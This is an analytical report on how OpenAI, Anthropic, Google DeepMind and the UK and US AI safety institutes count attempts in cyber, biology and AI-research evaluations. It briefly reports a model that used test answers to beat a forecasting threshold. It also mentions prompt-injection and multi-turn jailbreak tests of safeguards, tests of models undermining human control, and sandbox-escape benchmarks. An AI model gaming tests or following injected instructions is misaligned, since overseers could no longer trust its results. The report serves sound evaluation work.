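Solved counts are also hard to compare across cards because the set of challenges changes. On FrontierCyber, which tests whether a model can find unknown flaws in current software and hardware, Irregular counted 19 of 197 challenges solved by Sol in July (10%) and 34 of 226 in September (15%). OpenAI did not explain the change. Comparing Sol with Astra within the September card is more useful because both were tested on the same 226 challenges, of which Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86.

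### From attempts to tokens

OpenAI began to change its approach in July. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it said it would show a curve across levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score, to give a fuller picture of what a model can do and how much effort it takes. OpenAI no longer listed its own cyber range among the tests, but it kept CVE-Bench, with the same three attempts and the same explanation.

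It also replaced the capture-the-flag tasks, because models could now solve most of the old ones. The new set had 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7%. OpenAI's written description does not give the number of attempts or the scoring rule. Unless OpenAI left some tasks out, the score is not simply the percentage of the 63 tasks solved, because solving 61 would give 96.8% and solving 60 would give 95.2%. It could be an average over attempts or a pass@k estimate.

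In the September card for Astra, OpenAI retired both the capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench as saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Counting the best of several attempts can make a test saturate sooner. A model that solves every task half the time scores over 99.9% at pass@12, but only 50% at pass@1. With pass@1, the capture-the-flag tasks might have stayed informative for longer, though not indefinitely, since CVE-Bench used pass@1 and still became saturated.

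Both of the retired tests had served to assess the High level, and OpenAI now needed evidence about the Critical level. It chose harder tests, some of which it had already introduced in July for information only:

| Test | Number of tasks | What the model must do | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 | Exploit known flaws in a browser component | Combined progress over five attempts |
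| ExploitGym | 869 | Turn known flaws into working attacks | Success rate plotted against output tokens |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 183 | Find flaws in browser components | pass@1 plotted against output tokens (July description) |
| SRE-Bench | 262 | Work out how programs function without their source code | pass@1 and pass@4 |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 | Break out of restricted software environments | Share of tasks solved |

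Output tokens are the tokens a model writes, including its reasoning, and they roughly measure the computing power behind a result. OpenAI said it used them on SEC-Bench Pro to measure how the ability to find bugs grows with the computing power a model uses while working on a task. A graph of scores against output tokens shows whether a new model solves more tasks with the same computing power, or only because it works for longer.

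The way attempts are counted still matters in such a graph, because a model could write a million tokens in one long attempt or in ten short ones, and ten fresh starts make it easier to abandon a bad approach. OpenAI specified pass@1 for SEC-Bench Pro, so each point refers to single attempts. Its description of ExploitGym doesn't say how many attempts were allowed. For pass@4 on SRE-Bench, OpenAI added up the tokens from all four attempts, which is a sensible way to account for the retries.

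Scores also depend on the limits on each attempt. In July, OpenAI stopped attempts at ExploitGym tasks after two hours in one set of results and after six in another. In September, it replaced the time limit with a token limit and cut the model off from the internet throughout each attempt. A model's curve could therefore shift between the two cards even if the model had not changed. The September card's comparison of Astra with Sol avoids this problem if OpenAI ran both under the new limits.

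OpenAI reported that Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 targets in Sandbox Bench and Sol on one, but its description does not include the number of attempts they had. This makes Astra's score of 45% hard to interpret on its own. The comparison between the models is more reliable, provided that they had the same number of attempts, because a gap of nine targets is unlikely to be due to chance.

OpenAI also relied on long supervised trials that did not produce a success rate. Its experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, without hints. Astra could use up to 64 subagents, additional AI agents that worked on parts of the problem. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It broke through the operating system's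 defences within 12 hours.

Each of these trials is best counted as one attempt, even though the subagents may have failed many times during it. A single success proves that the model can attack a particular target, but does not show how often it would succeed. The definition of Critical also refers to "many" hardened systems, so two targets are limited evidence that the model meets it. Irregular's results broaden the evidence somewhat, since Astra found unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

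OpenAI has been more explicit about retries when testing its safeguards. In one test for the Astra card, automated attackers tried to talk the model into giving harmful help over several turns of conversation. The attackers had n attempts, and the model passed only if it avoided unsafe assistance in all of them. The model's pass rate is therefore pass^n, and subtracting it from 1 gives the attackers' pass@n. OpenAI plotted the result against the number of attempts, so readers could compare different values of n. It could have done the same for capture-the-flag tasks, since 16 attempts per task are enough to estimate pass@k for every k from 1 to 16.

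OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17, 2026, covers two successor models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The company divided its cybersecurity tests into those it used to assess the Critical level and those that were only informational. Cybersecurity no longer has a group of tests for the High level, though biology still does.

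## How Anthropic counts attempts

In 2025, Anthropic's main rule for hacking tests was pass@30. As its models began to solve almost every task at least once in 30 attempts, the company turned to average success rates and single attempts. In biology and AI research, it has compared a model's best run with some thresholds and its average with others.

Anthropic's models are all named Claude. Sonnet models are cheaper than Opus models of the same generation, and Mythos Preview is a stronger model that the company did not release to the public. The table shows how Anthropic scored them on its main hacking tests.

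| Date | Model | Test | Attempts per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | Cybench, 37 of 40 tasks | Up to 30 | pass@1, pass@10 and pass@30 |
| October 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | CyberGym | 1 and 30 | pass@1 and pass@30 |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Cybench, 39 of 40 tasks | 30 | pass@1 |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Cybench, 37 of 40 tasks | 30 | pass@1 and pass@30 |
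| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | CyberGym, 1,507 tasks | 1 | pass@1 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Cybench, 35 of 40 tasks | 10 | pass@1 |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | CyberGym, 1,507 tasks | 1 | pass@1 |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Firefox 147, 50 groups of crashes | 5 | Average over attempts |

### The case for thirty attempts

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 2025) explains why the company prefers many attempts. Running a test many times is expensive, but the company argues that it better captures "the behavior of a motivated attacker or defender" facing a particular problem. Models several generations old also produced impressive results when given many attempts.

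Part of the evidence came from Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from hacking competitions. Anthropic left out three tasks that were difficult to set up. Given ten attempts at each of the other 37, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% and Sonnet 3.7 solved 35.9%. Sonnet 4.5 also scored higher with one attempt per task than Opus 4.1, a model only two months older, did with ten. Anthropic later gave Sonnet 4.5's single-attempt score as 60%, so nine more attempts added about 16 points.

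Anthropic reported a pass@10 score of 76.5% for Sonnet 4.5 on 37 tasks, and seems to have estimated it from more than ten attempts per task. With exactly ten attempts at each task, the score would be the share of the 37 tasks solved at least once, and the closest possible scores are 75.7% (28 tasks) and 78.4% (29 tasks). Anthropic probably applied the estimator of Chen and colleagues to a larger batch of attempts.

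The increase was larger on CyberGym, where a model gets a general description of a known flaw in an open-source program and has to reproduce the flaw. The public leaderboard allows $2 of model use per flaw, and within that limit Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9%. When Anthropic removed the limit and made 30 attempts per flaw, for a total of about $45 each, the score rose to 66.7%. Most of the gain probably came from the retries rather than the removal of the limit, since Anthropic later reported a single-attempt score of 29.8% for Sonnet 4.5 without mentioning a spending limit.

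CyberGym also tests whether a model can find unreported flaws. Sonnet 4.5 found new flaws in 5% of targets with one attempt and in over 33% with 30. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success on every target, 30 attempts would have found new flaws in about 79% of targets. The actual share was much lower because retries helped a lot with some targets and very little with others.

Counting any success is reasonable on CyberGym, because a reproduced flaw crashes the program and an attacker can see at once which attempt worked.

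### Thirty attempts in the system cards

Anthropic generally used pass@30 for the hacking tests in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. The tests combined Cybench with challenges that Anthropic had developed with outside experts. The company explained why each category of challenge mattered, and some of these explanations fit pass@30 better than others.

For attacks on web applications, Anthropic argued that even a moderate success rate could help an attacker, who can test an attack locally and loses little if it fails. This supports counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. For attacks on insecure software on a remote server, Anthropic considered consistent success a likely minimum requirement, partly because real systems resist repeated intrusion attempts. An average success rate would measure consistency better. For attacks across several machines, Anthropic warned that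 a high success rate over many attempts might not directly help novices, who need the model to do everything by itself, although it could help experts.

Despite these differences, Anthropic applied pass@30 to every category. In February 2026, for example, Opus 4.6 solved five of the seven challenges on remote servers at least once. This count doesn't show whether the model solved them consistently, which Anthropic had called necessary.

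Anthropic's policy set no formal capability threshold for hacking, so the scores had less direct consequences than they would have had at OpenAI. The company used the scores to inform its judgement, but no particular score required stronger safeguards.

By February, the any-success counts no longer distinguished Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 give the same results in all five categories, with each model solving 45 of 49 challenges. These totals include the Cybench tasks, all of which both models solved at least once in 30 attempts, so the four unsolved challenges must have been among Anthropic's own. Average success rates on Cybench still differed slightly, at 93% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet, and Anthropic declared the test saturated.

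Anthropic reported only a single-attempt score for Opus 4.6 on CyberGym. One attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks is enough for a fairly precise score, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points. But it doesn't show the effect of retries, which Anthropic's 30 attempts in October were meant to measure.

The change also made the results easy to misread. Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% on CyberGym with one attempt per task, almost exactly what Sonnet 4.5 had scored with 30. Someone who overlooked the number of attempts would see no progress in four months, when the single-attempt score had more than doubled from 29.8%.

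### Two Cybench scores for Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6 has a score of about 100% on Cybench under two different conventions. Anthropic's February card reports the figure as pass@30. Its April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports 100% at pass@1 for Opus 4.6, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cybersecurity results.

Both labels can be correct because the figures describe different sets of tasks. In February, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 93% of its attempts at 37 tasks and solved all 37 at least once. In April, Anthropic used only 35 tasks because of limits in its testing infrastructure, and the model averaged 100% on them. An average over 30 attempts at each task is a different measure from pass@30, which counts a task as solved if any of the 30 attempts succeeds.

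The smaller set of tasks does not fully explain the higher averages. Simply dropping two of the 37 tasks would have raised the averages most if the models had failed every attempt at those two. The last column shows the highest average each model could have reached this way, allowing for rounding.

| Model | pass@1 on 37 tasks (February) | pass@1 on 35 tasks (April) | Highest possible after dropping two tasks |
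|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 79% | 89% | 84% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 96% | 96% |
| Opus 4.6 | 93% | 100% | 99% |

Opus 4.5's score exceeds its maximum by 5 points, which is too much to attribute to chance if Anthropic made 30 attempts at each task. Anthropic may have repaired some tasks, changed the set-up and rerun the models, or replaced some tasks. The score had already changed once, from 82% on 39 tasks in November to 79% on 37 in February. Opus 4.5 therefore has three pass@1 scores on the same benchmark, spread over 10 points, so comparisons between models are safest within one card.

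Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench tasks in each of ten attempts, according to the blog post *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). These 350 straight successes suggest an average failure rate below about 1%. They are weaker evidence about any single task, because a model that solves a task 90% of the time has a 35% chance of solving it ten times in a row. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the strongest models.

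### Averages on harder tests

Anthropic dropped Cybench from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May. It kept CyberGym, still with one attempt per task. Opus 4.8 scored 78.8% on CyberGym, and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%. Anthropic also ran ExploitBench and averaged the results of three attempts.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview differed much more on a test based on the Firefox web browser. Anthropic took 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and asked each model to turn them into a working attack. Success meant reading a secret and copying it to another directory, in a test environment without some of the browser's usual defences. Each model had five attempts per group, or 250 in all. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 produced a full working attack in 8.8% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 70.8%.

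These are percentages of the 250 attempts, although Anthropic's text calls them percentages of "targets", which could suggest that a model got credit for a group of crashes if any of the five attempts worked. A score of 8.8% is exactly 22 of 250 attempts, but it would be 4.4 of the 50 groups, which is impossible. Anthropic's chart also uses 250 attempts as the total.

Anthropic could have published an any-success count for Opus 4.8 from the same attempts, and it would have given a different impression of the model. The 22 successes could have come from between five and 22 groups of crashes, so the figure would have been between 10% and 44%.

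On another test, OSS-Fuzz, the models look for unknown flaws in open-source projects, starting from about 830 entry points. Anthropic reported the share of entry points on which a model reached each level of progress, from a simple crash to taking control of the program. It did not give the number of attempts per entry point, so these shares could come from single attempts or from the best of several.

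By July, Anthropic had also dropped CyberGym. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 listed ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, the Firefox test and two additions, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym. For the later models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again used ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, the Firefox test and ExploitGym.

Anthropic has argued that repeated attempts better represent a determined attacker, and it has not publicly withdrawn that argument. But its averages understate what such an attacker could achieve by trying again.

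Anthropic has published both kinds of score for tests of its safeguards. One test for Sonnet 4.6 measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page to take control of an AI agent that reads it. The attacker had ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios. Anthropic reported the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, so readers could see how much repeated attempts helped the attacker.

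### Best and average runs in biology

In two of Anthropic's biology tests, an AI agent has to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus, from designing its genetic sequence to writing laboratory protocols. The agent gets a score between 0 and 1, and Anthropic reported the best of five attempts. Anthropic treated a score below 0.5 as evidence that a model did not need its level 3 safeguards, and a score above 0.8 as evidence that it did. Those safeguards are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

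Scoring a model by its best attempt is cautious at both thresholds, since it makes the model look more capable than its average would, but the score depends partly on luck. On the first test, Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, just under the upper threshold, while the older and smaller Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0.89. The difference had no practical effect, because Anthropic applied level 3 safeguards to both models.

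Newer tests of biological design use a model's mean score across attempts. In one, a model uses a small set of measurements to design RNA sequences to perform a function as well as possible. Anthropic ran each model eight times and compared its scores with those of 57 human specialists. It set one benchmark at the 75th percentile of the human scores and another at the best human score, and a model passes only if its mean exceeds them.

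The second benchmark is very demanding because it compares a model's average attempt with the best of 57 people. A model could beat the best human in three of its eight attempts and still fall short. Those three attempts would matter to someone with a laboratory, who could make the designs and keep the best one.

Each attempt's score is also a best-of-n score, because Anthropic grades the attempt by the best sequence it contains. In May, Anthropic added the median sequence's score because it distinguished better between recent models. Opus 4.8 scored 10.1 and Mythos Preview 11.2 for their best sequences, but 6.8 and 9.0 for their median sequences.

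Anthropic separately tested retries with memory by giving Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview reports from eight earlier attempts by Mythos Preview and asking them to improve on that work. Both models did better than without the reports, but they also had 24 hours instead of two and twice as many tokens, so the reports may not account for all of the improvement. Anthropic did not compare these results with the human specialists' scores, because the specialists had not seen earlier attempts.

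### Best and average runs in AI research

Anthropic used a set of AI research tasks to judge whether a model was close to automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. For Opus 4.6, it made 30 attempts at each task and usually reported the highest score. The thresholds did not all use the same statistic, as its main results show:

| Task | Threshold | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
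| Speed up low-level code | 100 times faster | Best attempt 190 times faster, mean also above the threshold |
| Forecast a time series, medium version | Error below 5.8 | Best attempt 5.76, the only one to pass |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | Best attempt 5.86 |
| Build a system that improves a weaker model's results | Score above 0.9 | Best attempt 0.975, mean also above the threshold |
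| Speed up the training of a small language model | Average of 4 times faster | 34 times faster |
| Train a four-legged robot | Score of 12 | Best attempts 21 and 22 on two versions, median also above the threshold |
| Fix 45 difficult software bugs | Average above 22.5 bugs | 21.24 bugs |

On the medium forecasting task, one attempt passed and the rest failed, so the outcome depended on which statistic Anthropic used. This was also true when Opus 4.5 had to improve a weaker model's results. Its best attempt scored 0.975 but its mean was below 0.9, and Anthropic recorded the threshold as crossed.

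Averaging had the opposite effect on the software bugs. Opus 4.6 needed credit for only two more bugs to exceed the threshold, so a pass@10 score would almost certainly have put it above. Anthropic had a reason to prefer the average here, because the threshold concerned whether a model could "reliably" complete most such tasks. The company specified ten attempts per bug, but the reported average of 21.24 cannot come from ten attempts, because the average of ten whole numbers has at most one decimal place. It could come from 25 attempts, the number Anthropic used for its general software score in the same card.

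Anthropic said it was not worried about some faults in its test software, such as grading failures, because it made 30 attempts and usually reported the best. If the software wrongly fails a few attempts, the highest score probably won't change. But reporting the best score doesn't protect against errors that inflate scores. Two attempts by Sonnet 4.6 beat the threshold on the hard forecasting task, but Anthropic read the transcripts and found that the model had used the test answers. Without this check, one of these attempts would have become the model's official best score.

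Anthropic also tested several snapshots from the training of Sonnet 4.6, including one without safety training, and reported the highest score on each dangerous-capability test to show the upper limit of the model's abilities. It found no statistically significant difference from the released version.

Anthropic made the opposite choice on a general test of how well Opus 4.6 used software tools. The model scored 62.7% at one setting and 59.5% at another, and Anthropic put the lower score in its main results to avoid "cherry-picking". This is consistent with its approach to dangerous capabilities, because overstating a model's strengths misleads customers, while understating its dangers could lead to weaker safeguards.

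The choice between best and average runs did not settle whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The model had passed most of the automated thresholds, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the job, even with three months of improvements to the tools around it.

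## How Google DeepMind and government testers count attempts

Google DeepMind counts a hacking challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, and it has allowed its Gemini models from 10 to 200 attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reports average success rates on short tasks and, on simulated networks, how many of ten attempts completed the whole attack. In 2024, AISI and its US counterpart published a joint report that also counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, but they gave every model the same number of attempts.

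### One success in up to 200 attempts

The rule appears in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The company's main hacking test has 50 capture-the-flag challenges covering four skills: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. The company concentrated on the twelve "hard" challenges.

The number of attempts depended on the model and sometimes on the difficulty of the challenge. The last three columns of the table show the probability that a model would get credit for a challenge if its true success rate were 0.2%, 1% or 5%.

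| Model | Attempts per challenge | Credit if p = 0.2% | Credit if p = 1% | Credit if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | 10 to 30 | 2–6% | 10–26% | 40–79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (hard challenges) | 50 | 10% | 39% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 14% | 53% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 18% | 63% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | 33% | 87% | over 99.9% |

A challenge that a model solves once in a hundred attempts would probably count as unsolved for the 2.0 models and as solved for 2.5 Flash.

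Google DeepMind said it had increased the number of attempts for newer models to get a better signal on difficult tasks that they rarely solve. That fits the change from the 2.0 to the 2.5 models, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro had fewer attempts than 2.5 Pro. The company also listed more attempts among Gemini 3 Pro's advantages over earlier generations. By its own figures, Gemini 3 Pro had more attempts than the 2.0 models and 2.5 Deep Think, but not more than 2.5 Pro or 2.5 Flash.

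These differences don't explain the main result, that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges and the Gemini 2.5 models solved six. Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash had more attempts than Gemini 3 Pro, so giving all three the same number would, if anything, have widened the gap. If the figure of six is for Deep Think, another 25 attempts per challenge would be expected to raise its count to fewer than eight.

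Other changes could explain part of the rise from six to 11. Gemini 3 Pro could take more steps in each attempt than the 40 allowed to earlier models. It also had a custom web search tool, a tool for reading long files, and Python on Windows systems, which the earlier models lacked. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the results were not strictly comparable. It prioritized measuring the newest model accurately over keeping the test the same, because older models are further from the dangerous level. This is sensible for a safety decision, but it makes the rise an imprecise measure of progress.

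The company also uses "attempt" in a second sense. At each step, the test software gives the model up to five attempts to produce a valid command, and shows it the error message after each invalid one. These retries happen within a single one of the 75 attempts at the challenge.

### How 11 of 12 became "not reached"

Google DeepMind's policy defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the critical level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional harm. The company also sets an alert threshold below each critical level, to show when a model may reach that level before the next assessment.

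Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, which put it above the alert threshold. It solved two of the 11 by unintended shortcuts, but the company's experts thought this made little difference. Counting a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds works well for this kind of alert, because a false alarm leads to some extra testing and perhaps some unnecessary safeguards, while a missed warning could leave the company unprepared.

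Google DeepMind tested for the critical level with 13 newer and harder challenges, which simulate entire attacks. In a typical one, the model must scout a network, exploit a flaw, map the network from the inside and then exploit a second flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, but kept its cybersecurity safeguards in place as a precaution.

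Zero is the most informative score under an any-success rule, because a model that never succeeds also scores zero under every other convention. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model had a 30% chance of getting through each of four stages, which gives it a 0.8% chance of completing a whole attack. With 75 attempts at each of 13 such challenges, the chance of no successes would be 0.04%. With ten attempts at each, it would be 35%. Google DeepMind gave 75 as the general number of attempts for Gemini 3 Pro, but it called the results on the new challenges preliminary and did not separately state how many attempts they involved.

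Readers also learn little about partial help from a zero for complete attacks. Google DeepMind believes AI could make sophisticated attacks cheaper through "full or partial automation" of the key skills. A model that completed three of the four stages and left the last to a human expert would score zero on the new challenges, although it might have saved the expert most of the work. The company did not publish how far Gemini 3 Pro got.

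### Solved challenges and average savings

The stated aim of the hacking tests is to estimate how much, on average, the model would reduce costs for people attempting high-impact cyberattacks. To interpret the results, the company studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years. It worked with one or two experts on each attack to estimate what each phase had cost and how much of that phase AI could foreseeably automate.

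Counting a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds is a poor way to measure how much a model saves attackers on average. An attacker who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds needs 1/p attempts on average, where p is the success rate per attempt. That is two attempts for a challenge with a 50% success rate and 100 for one with a 1% rate. The second challenge costs the attacker 50 times as much in model use, and checking the failed attempts may also take far longer. But if Gemini 3 Pro solves both challenges at least once in 75 attempts, each adds one to its count.

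The published result is therefore consistent with an average success rate anywhere from about 1.2% to 92%. Gemini 3 Pro made 75 attempts at each of the 12 hard challenges, or 900 in total, and solved 11 of the challenges. The average would be 1.2% if it succeeded once on each of those 11, and 92% if it succeeded on every attempt at them.

Google DeepMind's own experts reviewed the results before deciding whether the model had reached the critical level, and they could consider how often it succeeded. Outside readers would need the number of successes on each challenge and the average cost of an attempt to check that judgement.

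The company counted attempts differently in other tests in the same report. For multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry, it shuffled the answers, asked each question several times and reported the overall proportion correct. On AI research tasks, it mostly used the best of 16 attempts.

### Later Gemini reports

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) does not give the number of hacking challenges the model solved. The company wrote that the model was more capable in cybersecurity than Gemini 3 Pro and had again reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. The company referred readers to the November report for details of the tests. Without the number of challenges solved or the number of attempts, nobody outside the company can tell how large the increase was.

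The card also compares the model's results with and without Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing power to reason about a problem. After the company accounted for the extra computing power, the model did "considerably worse" with Deep Think than without. Even with a lot of computing power, Deep Think showed no sign of greater hacking ability. Accounting for computing power brings the comparison closer to the stated aim than a count of solved tasks does. If one attempt with Deep Think uses as much computing power as ten ordinary attempts, an attacker should compare its chance of success with the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds.

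Google DeepMind counted inconsistent success as success in its hacking challenges, but it used a stricter standard in its tests for misalignment, which measure whether a model could undermine human control. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost 100% of the time on three challenges in situational awareness (the ability to work out and use facts about its own circumstances) that no earlier model had solved consistently. But its results on the other challenges were inconsistent, and Google DeepMind gave this as the reason the model stayed below the alert threshold.

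The two risks arguably call for different treatment, because a criminal can discard a model's failed attempts, whereas a model trying to evade its overseers may not get a second chance. But the company did not make this argument in the card. An alert threshold is also supposed to give early warning, and an ability that appears only occasionally in one model may be reliable in the next.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" to its policy in some fields, according to an update to one of its posts (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses Argon against these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for loss of control. For cybersecurity, it assesses Argon against the critical level and has separate sections on elicitation and independent testing. The company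 changed the number of attempts, the step limits and the tools between earlier models, so readers should check all three before comparing Argon's hacking results with those of Gemini 3 Pro.

### The joint report of 2024

In 2024, the US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes, as both were then called, jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For many tasks they used "Pass@N", which counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. They used it only for tasks where a user could efficiently check whether the agent had succeeded, and so could keep trying until it did.

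The institutes used the same rule as Google DeepMind, except that they held N constant across models. They also gave every model the same maximum number of messages, so no model could gain an advantage from extra attempts or messages. The two Sonnet models could still have benefited from better-suited software, because the institutes had optimised their agents mainly for those models.

The same number of attempts can cost more with one model than with another. US AISI and UK AISI noted that they had not adjusted for this, and that all the models had cost much less than a human doing the same work. A real user could spend the savings on more attempts, so the results may understate what the models could do. Testers could instead set N by cost, giving each model as many attempts as a human expert's fee would buy. This would show more directly how much attackers could save, but N would change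 whenever prices did.

The two institutes ran their tests separately. The American one used Cybench, which Anthropic also used, and reported average success rates, results for each task and the number of messages the agents needed. The results for each task show whether two models with the same overall score solved the same tasks. The phrase "average success rate" is ambiguous, because a pass@N score is also an average over tasks.

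Some attempts also included retries. Agents normally submitted one answer, which ended the attempt. But on certain tasks where a user could easily recognise success, US AISI and UK AISI let the agent continue until it found a correct solution or ran out of time. Retrying makes little difference if the answer is a long random string that can't be guessed, but it would matter much more for a task with only a few plausible answers.

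The institutes based their error ranges on the spread of scores across tasks. If a model solved 20 of 40 tasks at least once, the standard error would be 8 percentage points.

### Completed attacks out of ten

By 2026 the British institute, AISI, had built cyber ranges as well as short tasks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also described a longer test called "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

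Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Across all ten, it completed an average of 22 steps. The three complete attacks account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps each. That is more than halfway through the 32-step range, which neither an any-success count nor the 30% completion rate would have shown.

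AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview did better, completing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. That version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

Because AISI published both the successes and the number of attempts, readers can calculate other scores and error ranges, as in the last three columns here:

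| Model and range | Completed | 95% range for the true success rate | pass@3 | Any success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 71% | Yes |
| Mythos Preview (later version), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 97% | Yes |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 71% | Yes |
| Mythos Preview (later version), Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 71% | Yes |

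Google DeepMind's rule would have given all four results the same score. AISI's figures show differences between them, but only as weak evidence of differences in ability. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap of three or more successes would occur about 26% of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower is therefore useful additional evidence that the later version had improved.

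AISI also plotted the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones against the number of tokens used, up to 100 million, and expected the models to improve further with more tokens. Around each line, it shaded the range from the worst attempt to the best. The top of the shaded area is a best-of-n score, so unlike the average, it would tend to rise if AISI made more attempts.

These networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. In December 2026 the institute reported a result on a harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The network was hardened and had no planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The range had no active defenders, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a set-up error gave the models some extra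 access at the start.

When every attempt succeeds, pass@1, pass@k and pass^k are all 100%, so the choice between them doesn't matter. The number of attempts still matters, because ten successes in a row would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%. It also matters whether any of the incomplete runs were really failures by the model.

### Reliable success on a fixed budget

AISI also converts success rates on its short tasks into a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. It measures length by the time a human expert would need. It timed people on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI mostly reports the horizon for 80% reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to succeed in 80% of attempts at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

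The required reliability applies to single attempts, so the measure should be grouped with pass@1 scores. Counting a task as completed if any attempt succeeds would give much longer horizons. With ten attempts, a model has an 80% chance of at least one success on a task it completes just 15% of the time.

AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, although it knew that this understated what the models could do. It wanted to follow progress over time, and a fixed limit and simple agent software kept the conditions the same. Google DeepMind instead gave Gemini 3 Pro more steps and better tools than its predecessors. Such changes make a trend harder to measure, but looser limits are better for finding out whether a model has already reached a dangerous level.

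In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI calculated the error ranges by bootstrapping both the tasks and the attempts.

The test is nearly too easy for the newest models, even under the token limit. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them in every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also completed the sixth every time. Success rates without the limit are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

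## Taking the best run on graded research tasks

Many research tasks have no natural pass mark. If a model has to make a program faster, one attempt may halve the running time while another saves only a tenth, and the testers must decide what to report. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly report the best attempt. That score depends on how the testers divide the available time between attempts, and is realistic only if someone using the model could also tell which attempt was best.

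### One long run or many short ones

The research organisation METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a human engineer several hours, in 2024. In one task, Optimize LLM Foundry, the agent tries to speed up a script that takes 300 seconds to fine-tune a language model.

METR compared AI agents with human experts who had the same amount of time. An agent's 32 hours could be divided into one run of 32 hours, four runs of eight hours or 16 runs of two hours, and only the best run counted. In a long run, the agent can build on its earlier work. With several short runs, a bad early decision affects only one of them. Short runs can also happen at the same time, so testers with enough computers can finish all 16 two-hour runs in two hours.

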